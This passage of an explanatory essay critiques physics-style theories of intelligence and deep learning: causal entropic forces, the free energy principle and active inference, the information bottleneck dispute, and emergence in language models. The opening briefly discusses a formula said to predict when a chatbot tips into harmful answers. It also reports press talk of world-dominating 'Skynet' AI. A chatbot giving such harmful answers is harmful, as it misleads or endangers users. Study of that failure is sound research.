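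Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* emphasized that changing the order of questions changed GPT-2's answers. The explicit formula adds a contribution from each part of the conversation, and a sum is the same in any order, so the effect must come from the vectors that the real network computes or from the different answers along the way. In the article, outside critic Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield compared the approach to "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". According to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*, Xing added that the formula leaves out safety training and that the tests used older models. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same principles as advanced ones and that some have billions of parameters.

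Johnson argues in Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* that the work has legal consequences, because once someone understands how a chatbot fails, the harm is foreseeable and its developer should have taken measures. Developers can already foresee from published safety tests that their chatbots will sometimes give harmful answers. To show that the formula made a particular failure foreseeable, someone would have to calculate n* for that chatbot, which only its developer or someone else with access to its internal vectors could do.

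## Universal equations for intelligence: causal entropic forces and the free energy principle

Johnson and Huo's formula describes one way one kind of system can fail. Two older theories try to derive intelligent behavior in general from a single equation. In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a force that pushes a system toward having more possible futures. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle in the mid-2000s. It has grown into a large research program, and the company Verses has built AI systems on it.

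### A force toward more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define the force as

F = T∇S

S is the "causal path entropy" of the system's present state. It measures how many different paths the system could follow from that state during a fixed time τ, and how evenly probability is spread among them. The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest. T sets the strength of the force. "Causal Entropic Forces" calls T a temperature, but its value isn't measured. Whoever runs the simulation chooses both T and τ.

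Suppose a particle sits on a row of five squares, moves one square left or right at each step, and can't leave the row. If τ is two steps, it has four possible paths from the middle square, three from the squares beside it and two from either end. If the allowed paths are equally likely, S is the logarithm of their number (leaving out a physical constant), which is 1.39 for the middle square, 1.10 for the squares beside it and 0.69 for the ends. The force therefore points toward the middle.

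Ordinary entropic forces are real. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer's innovation was to count future paths instead of present arrangements, and they simulated the result in four simple systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the center.
- A cart swung up a pole that was hanging from it and kept the pole upright, a position from which it could easily swing the pole to any other angle.
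- A disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside.
- Two discs in separate compartments pushed down together on the two handles of a string, which brought a third disc within reach.

Wissner-Gross and Freer modeled their last two simulations on tests of tool use and cooperation in animals, and suggested that causal entropic forces might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behavior. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reported that a single equation could describe intelligence. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* extended the idea to superintelligence that dominates the world.

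The names "tool" and "animal" make the third simulation sound more impressive than it is. A crow in the original kind of experiment has to want something and find a way to get it. In the simulation, the formula counts the possible paths of every disc, including the one in the tube, so freeing that disc directly raises S, the quantity that the force increases.

### What would push the particle?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the New Yorker that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave as if they could look ahead. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) reports the objection and partly rejects it, because physicists often learn by asking what would happen under a different law. But Ball came to share their doubts about the publicity. A video for Wissner-Gross's startup, Entropica, said its software could "earn money trading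 stocks, without being told to do so". Ball couldn't tell whether it had made any money or only done well in a simple simulation.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, also points out a problem in the mathematics. If the random kicks to a particle are equally strong everywhere, each kick adds the same amount of entropy, so S is the same in every state and the force is zero. Walls make no difference if the particle bounces off them elastically, because a bounce redirects a path without removing it. In the five-square example, the force exists only because the edges eliminate paths. If the edges redirected paths instead, all five squares would have four paths and nothing would push the particle to the middle. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation does give zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, but Kappen notes that they describe the collisions in their examples as elastic. On Kappen's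 reading, the formula can't explain the particle in the box or the pole. It might explain the other two simulations if some of the variables are hidden, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention hidden variables.

Even a correct version would be a doubtful definition of intelligence. Checkmate ends a game of chess, so a player who only wanted to keep many future moves open would avoid winning. Wissner-Gross and Freer say that Go programs had begun to beat people by maximizing the accessible future states of the game, but the programs they cite played out many possible games and favored the moves that led to more wins.

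A newer proposal of this kind, *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), attributes the evolution of intelligent agents to a drive toward "ever more effective pathways for generalised dissipation", which it says is behind all large-scale physical processes. It also says intelligent agents differ from simpler systems in having internal structure that makes predictions. Whirlpools also dissipate energy, so a theory of intelligence needs to explain the predictive structure.

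### Path entropy as a reward for exploring agents

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by simulating many futures with a learned model of its world. The force is then a goal that a programmer gives to a planner rather than a law of physics, and researchers still use this narrower idea. For example, *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes simulated agents that estimate S at their location and move in the direction that increases it.

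Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, developed a related reward called the maximum occupancy principle. In its simplest form, the agent's reward at each step is the entropy of its choice. If it picks evenly among five moves, the reward is ln 5, or 1.61, and if only one move is possible, the reward is zero. If each future step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that can keep choosing evenly among five moves forever has a total reward of 1.61 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 16.1. A dead agent, which can only stay where it is, has a total of zero. The agent therefore avoids starving without any separate reward for staying alive.

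In one simulation, a "mouse" had to get past a "cat" to reach food. It often led the cat around an obstacle before going for the food, circling clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A comparison agent, rewarded only for being alive and given enough random moves to match the mouse's average lifetime, went clockwise in 90% of its rotations. Both agents survived, so the effect of the entropy reward was to make behavior more varied. This is a much smaller claim than a theory of intelligence, but it was tested against a baseline and could have turned out false.

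### What free energy measures

Friston's principle also has an entropy-like quantity at its center, but the system is supposed to make it small. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives the formula, in slightly different letters, as

F = KL[q(s)‖p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is an observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The probabilities p come from a "generative model", which specifies how likely each hidden state is and what observations it tends to produce. Bayes' rule turns this model into p(s|o), the correct probability of each state given the observation, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of that probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the two, and is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large for observations that the model considers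 improbable. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office. Despite its name, F is a pure number, not an amount of energy.

*An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, a review from November 2026, uses wine to explain these terms. Suppose a blindfolded taster knows that a glass contains either Chablis or Barolo, with equal probability, and that Chablis smells of citrus 80% of the time and Barolo 10%. The probability of smelling citrus is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so if the taster smells it, the surprise is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Chablis is then 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%.

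| Taster's estimate | KL gap | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% Chablis, 50% Barolo | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 99% Chablis, 1% Barolo | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 89% Chablis, 11% Barolo | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

F is lowest when the taster's estimate is the one Bayes' rule gives. With two wines, using Bayes' rule directly is easier, but with thousands of hidden states the exact calculation can be impossible, and lowering F step by step gives a workable approximation. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call this variational inference. Radomski and Dołęga (2024) point out in *Forced Friends* that this part of Friston's theory simply restates that method.

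The free energy principle adds action to inference. Once the agent's estimate is as good as it can be, the agent can lower F only by acting to change what it observes. But avoiding surprise is a poor goal by itself, since an agent could achieve it by sitting in a dark, quiet room. Active inference, Friston's theory of action, therefore builds the agent's goals into the probabilities, so that a hungry animal "expects" to be fed and acts to make this come true. The agent scores each possible action by its expected free energy, which is the gap between the states it predicts and the states it prefers, plus the ambiguity of the observations it would get. The researcher has to specify which states an animal or a robot prefers, because the equation doesn't determine them.

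### Why almost any system minimizes something like F

If we can choose p after watching a system, we can nearly always find one that makes the system seem to be trying to avoid surprise. Suppose we film a marble in a shaking bowl and find it near the bottom 90% of the time and near the rim 10% of the time. If we use these frequencies as p, the surprise is 0.11 at the bottom and 2.30 at the rim, so the marble reduces its surprise whenever it rolls down. This description is true, but it adds nothing to what we had already seen, because we got the probabilities by watching the marble.

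Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) give the general version in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They consider any system with random fluctuations that settles until the probability of finding it in each state stops changing. Apart from a correction term, its average motion then has a part that moves toward lower surprise and a part that circulates at a constant level of surprise. They describe the principle as "(almost) tautological".

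A similar redescription works for neural networks. If training reduces an error L, we can define a probability proportional to e^(−L), and the surprise is then L plus a constant. A language model doesn't need this step, because its pretraining error is already the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token. Pretraining does minimize surprise about text, but developers knew this without Friston's principle. In 2022 Takuya Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston studied a class of simplified networks whose activity and learning both reduce the same cost. They proved that this cost can be rewritten as a free energy, with some of the network's settings corresponding to prior beliefs. This may help researchers work out what a network implicitly assumes about its inputs. But rewriting the cost doesn't change what the network does, so the network's successes are not evidence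 for the theory.

### Markov blankets and the physics of the principle

Friston also makes the stronger claim, which doesn't hold for the marble, that a system's internal states can come to represent the world outside it. The system needs a boundary for this, which Friston defines with a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. If a cell's membrane were a perfect Markov blanket, someone who knew the membrane's exact state could learn nothing more about the cell's interior by examining the cell's surroundings.

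In statistics, a Markov blanket belongs to a model and identifies which variables a researcher can ignore. It may change if the researcher adds or removes a variable. Friston's followers often treat the blanket as a real boundary between an organism and its world. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a different use of the concept, and that the mathematics doesn't justify it without further assumptions about what organisms are.

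In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the physics in about the simplest systems to which the principle could apply. In these systems, a few variables influence one another weakly and in proportion to their values, with some random noise. They found that the conditions the principle requires all hold at once only for a very narrow range of such systems. In particular, sensing and acting have to be symmetrical in a way that is very unusual for living things.

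A system can lack a Markov blanket even if its inside and outside affect each other only through sensors and actions. Suppose a heating controller keeps a running average of past temperatures. Even if we know the present temperature reading and heater setting, a low average is a clue that it is cold outdoors, because the cold lowered the earlier readings. The inside and outside remain correlated because they share a history.

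Aguilera and colleagues also object to a later step, which uses the average motion of many systems with the same sensor readings as a guide to what a single system will do. Suppose half the rooms at 20 degrees are warming by one degree an hour and half are cooling by one degree an hour. The average change is zero, but every room's temperature is changing. They compare this step to saying that a population of organisms maximizes its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do next.

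In his reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that these derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He argues that this isn't fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths instead of momentary states would apply much more widely. Aguilera and colleagues think more complex systems are unlikely to meet the conditions that simple ones fail, but they didn't prove it, so neither side has settled whether the mathematics applies to a brain.

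### Does a principle need to be falsifiable?

Friston and colleagues say that asking for a test of the free energy principle misunderstands it. They compare it to Hamilton's principle in mechanics, often called the principle of least action. For a thrown ball, physicists subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at each moment and add up the results along the path. The ball takes a path on which tiny changes leave this total, called the action, essentially unchanged. Friston and colleagues note that the principle isn't a set of instructions for throwing a ball. A physicist can use it to calculate where a particular ball will go, and an observation can contradict that calculation. In the same way, they say, the free energy principle is not falsifiable as mathematics, but a researcher who uses it with a specific generative model has committed to a theory that can be falsified.

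This is a reasonable defense, since nobody refutes a theorem with an experiment. But if failures count only against the generative model, successes should not count as evidence for the principle. The comparison with mechanics also overlooks how much a physicist can establish beforehand. The mass of a ball and the strength of gravity can be measured separately, and they determine the action. But researchers usually have to infer an animal's generative model from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

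Radomski and Dołęga argue that Friston's free energy principle can't both be equivalent to Hamilton's principle and apply to organisms. Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy, while living things constantly take in and lose energy. They conclude that the two principles are at most analogous in their mathematical form. Friston and colleagues define "action" as the negative logarithm of a path's probability. This definition allows for random fluctuations, but it isn't the action of classical mechanics.

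They also use stronger language than this defense allows. They describe the result as a "physics of sentience", although the mathematics applies to any system that meets its conditions, whether or not it feels anything. Radomski and Dołęga note that the theory also uses "beliefs" in a weak sense. A thing can have a "belief" if some of its states can be read as probabilities.

The review of wine tasting shows how easily the framework can fit different results. If a taster learns to tell Meyer lemon from other citrus notes, this is "model expansion". If a taster stops distinguishing between lemon, lime and yuzu, this is "model reduction". To predict which will happen, a researcher would first have to measure how much each distinction improves the taster's predictions and how much complexity it adds. The review presents no new data and recommends that future studies compare active inference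 with other computational accounts.

### Active inference in AI

Some defenders of the principle have also had a commercial connection to it. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel list the Verses Research Lab in Los Angeles among their affiliations in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), another reply to Aguilera and colleagues. Friston became chief scientist at Verses.

In December 2023 Verses published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. Verses said it had found a path to artificial general intelligence through active inference. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system before OpenAI does, and Verses invited it to do so. Even if the free energy principle were true of everything that exists, that wouldn't show that Verses' software was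 close to general intelligence.

In 2025 Verses reported results for AXIOM, a system that learns to play simple video games by dividing the screen into objects and learning how they move and affect one another. AXIOM had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. Verses reported that it used a much smaller model than DreamerV3, a well-known system from Google DeepMind, and generally did better. Learning from little experience is valuable, and these results are at least measurements. But Verses both designed the games and ran the tests, and games about a few moving, colliding objects suit a system that starts out assuming that the world is made of objects. To find out how much the free energy calculation contributes, researchers would have to compare AXIOM with a system that has the same knowledge of objects but chooses its actions in an ordinary way. The results are also weak evidence about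 how well the method would work for language, programming or mathematics.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that a simpler theory predicts the same behavior as their free energy theory in a deterministic world where later rewards count for less. In that setting, their free energy agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent that earns a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead.

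Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, added uncertainty. Their agents lived on a grid of 25 squares with food sources at two opposite corners, and could find out whether a source had food only by standing on it. Lowering F gave exactly the same estimates as Bayes' rule, and the maximum occupancy agent updated its estimates in the same way, so the agents differed only in how they chose actions. The active inference agent mostly stayed near one food source. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long and chose about equally randomly, it traveled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent.

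The design of the world explains part of this difference. It has two food sources, and an agent standing on one gets a fully predictable reading for it, with an ambiguity of −ln 1, or 0. The reading for a source it isn't standing on has two equally likely values, with an ambiguity of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The total is 0.69 on a food source and 1.39 anywhere else, so active inference penalizes every step away from the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more in a world with uncertainty in many places. Moreno-Bote also helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards moving around widely. He and Mylonas say that their agent has no parameter to tune, but they set the weight on unpredictable outcomes to zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had found that raising this weight can draw an agent into a room where its actions have random effects.

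Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the two approaches are closely related because an agent that maximizes entropy acts like a living thing only if it is constrained to keep existing. In the grid world, the researchers supplied that constraint to both agents. They gave the active inference agent a low preference for running out of energy, and they left the maximum occupancy agent only one possible action once its energy ran out.

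## The information bottleneck theory of deep learning

Like the free energy principle, the information bottleneck theory uses a quantity from information theory to explain learning in general. But its supporters also made specific predictions about what happens inside a neural network during training. Within a year, other researchers found that these predictions failed for many networks.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

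Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures our uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know T. Suppose X is one of eight equally likely pictures, each showing a cat or a dog in one of four colors. Then H(X) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If T is only the species, knowing T leaves four possible pictures, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;T) is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

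In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek used this quantity to define a good summary. If X is the input, Y is what we want to predict and T is a summary of X, the best T minimizes

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term counts everything T retains about the input, and the second counts what T tells us about the answer. The number β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. If we want to predict the species and β is 2, the possible summaries score as follows:

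| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species and color | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Color only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Species only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest score is best, so T should keep the species and drop the color. (If β were 0.5, keeping nothing would be best.) This is a well-defined method for summarizing data, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists uses of it in neuroscience and speech recognition.

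In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the idea to neural networks by treating each layer as a summary of the input. In the networks they considered, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the input but can't recover what earlier layers lost. They argued that a network trained on a limited number of examples has to discard irrelevant detail to generalize, or perform well on new data, and concluded: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

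### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression in small networks. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible strings of twelve 0s and 1s, and the network had to learn which of two labels each string had. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron computed a weighted sum of its inputs and applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

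Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting points and saw two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this compression to randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Once the error is small, the differences between batches outweigh any consistent direction in the adjustments, so the weights wander at random. They argued that this wandering erases unneeded detail, and believed that the resulting compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" (fitting the training examples but doing poorly on new ones).

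They asked whether the findings would hold for larger networks and real problems. One of their results also complicated the theory. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase removed information about the label too, and they attributed most of the overfitting to that phase.

The theory spread quickly. Quanta Magazine's *New theory cracks open the black box of deep learning* (2017) reported in September that AI researchers were widely sharing a video of a talk Tishby gave in Berlin. A research blogger praised the theory in November. A week later, the blogger's post *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017) covered an anonymous conference submission that disputed it.

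### Replacing tanh

Andrew Saxe and colleagues presented that submission at the conference in 2018. In an updated version, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) first repeated the experiment with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code, and the tanh networks compressed as before. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function often used in practice that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the layers gained information about the input throughout training and showed no compression phase. Larger networks that classified handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

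Saxe and colleagues used a tiny network to explain why. It takes a number from a standard bell curve, multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. With 30 bins, every output above 0.933 falls into the top bin and every output below −0.933 into the bottom one. The measured information then depends on the weight:

| Weight | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
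| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

When the weight is large, nearly every tanh output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin holds little more than one bit of information about the input. Weights tend to grow during training, which makes a tanh network appear to compress. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more bins as the weights grow.

Saxe and colleagues also studied deep linear networks, in which each neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. In these networks they could calculate mutual information exactly, after assuming a fixed amount of noise in the layer's output. The linear networks didn't compress, though some generalized well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data did the opposite, compressing while they overfitted. Every combination therefore occurred:

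| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network in the original experiment | Tanh network with less data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network, some linear networks | Other linear networks |

This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs a compression phase to generalize. The explanation based on randomness failed too, because the tanh networks still compressed when Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness by using the whole training set for every update.

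Saxe and colleagues found more support for the idea that a network learns to ignore irrelevant detail. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that were only noise. The network's information about the noise rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. But it discarded the noise while it was learning from the useful inputs, not in a separate phase afterward.

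### The original authors' reply

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the dispute that followed on the conference's public review site. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tested two other estimation methods and still didn't find the two phases. Another group later tried a new estimator on Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's example and found both phases.

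Both sides had a point about estimation. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to fit each layer's outputs and found that bins with a fixed range consistently underestimated compression. A researcher could therefore make compression appear or disappear by choosing different bins, so it was unclear which value was correct.

### What the plots had measured

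Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the correct value of I(X;T) stays constant during training in the original tanh networks. These networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. If four cat pictures produce outputs of 0.961, 0.962, 0.963 and 0.964, all four fall into the same bin, but the exact output still identifies the picture. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, each layer almost certainly gives every input a different output, so I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. If the inputs can vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins narrower, the measured curves approached the constant value.

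The rise and fall in the 2017 plots therefore came from the binning. But Goldfeld and colleagues found that the plots did track a real effect, clustering. During training, the outputs for inputs with the same label moved closer together and began to share bins. A layer that clusters its outputs this way is sorting the inputs by label, even if it has lost no information about them.

Mutual information can change if the network itself is noisy, because noise makes nearby outputs hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to each hidden neuron's output and found that mutual information fell when the outputs clustered. They then trained the same network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters. Compression almost disappeared, yet accuracy on new data rose from 97% to 98%. One comparison can't show that compression is useless, but the result is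 consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that networks can generalize without it.

Saxe and colleagues' explanation was also incomplete. Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a noisy linear network and in a small network with a variant of ReLU, neither of which squeezes its outputs toward fixed limits. Clustering therefore does not require the flat ends of the tanh curve.

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter with networks that rounded every neuron's output to one of 256 values during training. The rounding was part of the network's calculation, so they could compute mutual information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed in every case. The last hidden layer also compressed in tanh networks, but no hidden layer did in ReLU networks. A ReLU network for handwritten digits compressed slightly when everything had to pass through a layer of two neurons,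 though its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks scored above 95%, but mutual information stayed at its maximum in almost all their layers throughout training, so the plots showed nothing about how they learned.

Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that whether a compression phase appears depends on the network. They list 21 studies, of which six observed the phase, six didn't and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six that didn't observe it.

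### Why the theory could be corrected

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby specified a network, a task, a number of bins and a quantity that was supposed to fall, and they shared their code. Critics could change one thing at a time, such as the activation function or the width of the bins, and check whether the result still held. Nobody could test the resonance theory of the brain described earlier this way, because its author gave no procedure for measuring ψ.

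The definition of mutual information was never in dispute. The mistake was to assume that the binned number measured it. An operational definition doesn't prevent this kind of error, but a published one lets other people find it. (A related debate concerns whether scoring choices create apparent jumps in language models' abilities.)

### A bound that does hold

Saxe and colleagues had said that their results counted against one theory of deep learning, not against the bottleneck principle itself. Researchers have since proved a narrower result about compression. In 2019 Schwartz-Ziv and others had conjectured that the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data, is at most roughly

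√(2^I(X;T) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. If this were true, removing one bit of information about the input would halve the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. But the conjecture treats the layers that produce T as if they were fixed in advance, when in fact they learn from the same examples. Suppose those layers memorize the label of every training picture and output "cat" for everything else. T then contains at most one bit, but the network calls every new dog a cat.

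Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that accounts for this. Its main part grows with

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) ÷ n)

I(X;T|Y) is the information T contains about the input beyond its information about the label. In the example of the eight pictures, this is the 2 bits about color. I(φ;S) measures how much the trained layers, φ, depend on the particular training set, S. It is large when the layers memorize the training pictures. The bound also accounts for the choice of bins. Wide bins lower the measured information, but the bound adds a penalty for how much they change the network's error.

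Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the generalization gap, but "not the only or necessary way", which contradicts the 2015 claim that it was necessary. They also trained 540 image classifiers and checked which quantities predicted the gap. The best measure of compression alone had a correlation of 0.72 with the gap, and adding the second term raised this to 0.85. The rank correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.86.

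### Applications to language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) reports that language models go through the two phases. During pretraining, the vectors of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first gained information about the text to be predicted and then slowly lost information about the input. Smaller models compressed the input poorly late in training. Across six model families, models closer to optimal compression tended to score better on six benchmarks.

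The measurement again depends on simplifications. Conklin and colleagues compare each vector's direction with a set of random directions and divide each vector among those directions according to how close they are, a softer form of binning. They then average the result over all layers. In most of their results, "the input" is a single token, and it is never more than four, because longer passages repeat too rarely to analyze. They define a model's "optimality" as its information about the output divided by its information about the input, so a perfect score is 1, though they acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter. The finding is therefore about a particular summary of the model's vectors, and doesn't show that the model has discarded everything irrelevant in its training data. To show that compression explains the benchmark scores, researchers would also have to rule out simpler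 explanations, such as larger models both compressing more and performing better.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives reasons to expect less compression. Language models have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so tend to preserve information, and other studies have found very rich information even in late layers. Both accounts can be right, because an averaged measure of information can fall while the exact vectors still contain that information, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' deterministic networks.

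Other researchers use the formula more loosely. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) presents theorems about how language models learn shortcuts in reasoning, including one on the "inevitability" of a kind of collapse. It analyzes training with a bottleneck formula that it calls "a conceptual surrogate rather than the exact training loss". A theorem about the surrogate applies to a real model only if the model's training behaves like the surrogate, which someone would have to test.

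*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) instead uses a version of the bottleneck as the training goal for models that write out their reasoning. Saxe and colleagues had suggested that the principle might lead to new training methods. A developer can test such a method by comparing the model's accuracy and reasoning length with those of a model trained in the ordinary way. This test works whether or not networks compress on their own.

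## Emergence and phase transitions in language models

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's compression phase could appear or disappear depending on how researchers measured information. A similar dispute began in 2022 over abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly as developers made language models larger. Researchers called these abilities "emergent" and compared their arrival to a phase transition, such as water freezing. (They were comparing different models, whereas Johnson and Huo's tipping points occur within a single model's answer.)

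### Phase transitions and emergence in physics

In a phase transition, the collective behavior of many interacting parts changes sharply while some condition, called the control parameter, changes smoothly. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a measurable quantity that is typically zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. In iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetization, which measures how well the atoms' magnetic directions line up. In the simplest textbook model of a magnet, magnetization is 96% of its maximum at half the critical temperature, 53% at nine tenths of it, 17% at 99% of it, and zero at or above it.

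The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a cluster of a few hundred atoms, magnetization fades smoothly. The curve gets steeper near the critical temperature as the number of atoms grows, and an ordinary piece of iron has so many atoms that nobody could measure the remaining smoothness. Physicists who suspect a phase transition in a simulation therefore run it at several sizes and check whether the curve steepens.

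Emergence is a broader idea, and it doesn't have to be sudden. The physicist Philip Anderson made it famous in a 1972 essay, "More is Different". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain that the "different" things are new variables and rules that describe a large system without referring to its smallest parts. Engineers can use water's pressure and density to calculate how it flows, for example, and ignore the individual molecules. Anderson was especially interested in broken symmetry. The laws that govern iron atoms favor no direction, but a magnetized piece of iron has a magnetic field that points in a particular direction, so physicists need a new variable to describe it.

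### Abilities that appeared with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) traced their definition of emergence to Anderson but changed its meaning. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance until the models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. They called this a phase transition, which they defined loosely as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

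One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, later did better than guessing.

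In these graphs, the amount of computation used in training corresponds to temperature, and the test score corresponds to magnetization. A physicist can change the temperature while keeping everything else fixed, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that "scale" combines a vast body of text with billions of parameters that depend on one another. Wei and colleagues also couldn't check whether the curve steepens in larger systems, because size was already the variable they were changing. They noted that the threshold isn't a fixed property of an ability, since better training data may lower it.

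The press emphasized surprise. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) described BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, including naming a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models wrote nonsense, those of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Only about 5% of the tasks showed sudden "breakthroughs", and when the researchers made the emoji task multiple-choice, the improvement became more gradual. The television program *60 Minutes* went further and said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls this claim an exaggeration.

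Policy writers used the sudden jumps as a reason to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" as one of three challenges for regulators and reprinted a chart from Wei and colleagues, noting that the phenomenon was under debate. Its case also rested on the fact that users find new abilities in a model after its release by giving it tools or better prompts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models before release, described capabilities that appear to "emerge" from thin air. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, credited Wei and colleagues with making the phase transition "concrete and rigorous", though they had offered only the loose definition above.

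### How a scoring rule can create a jump

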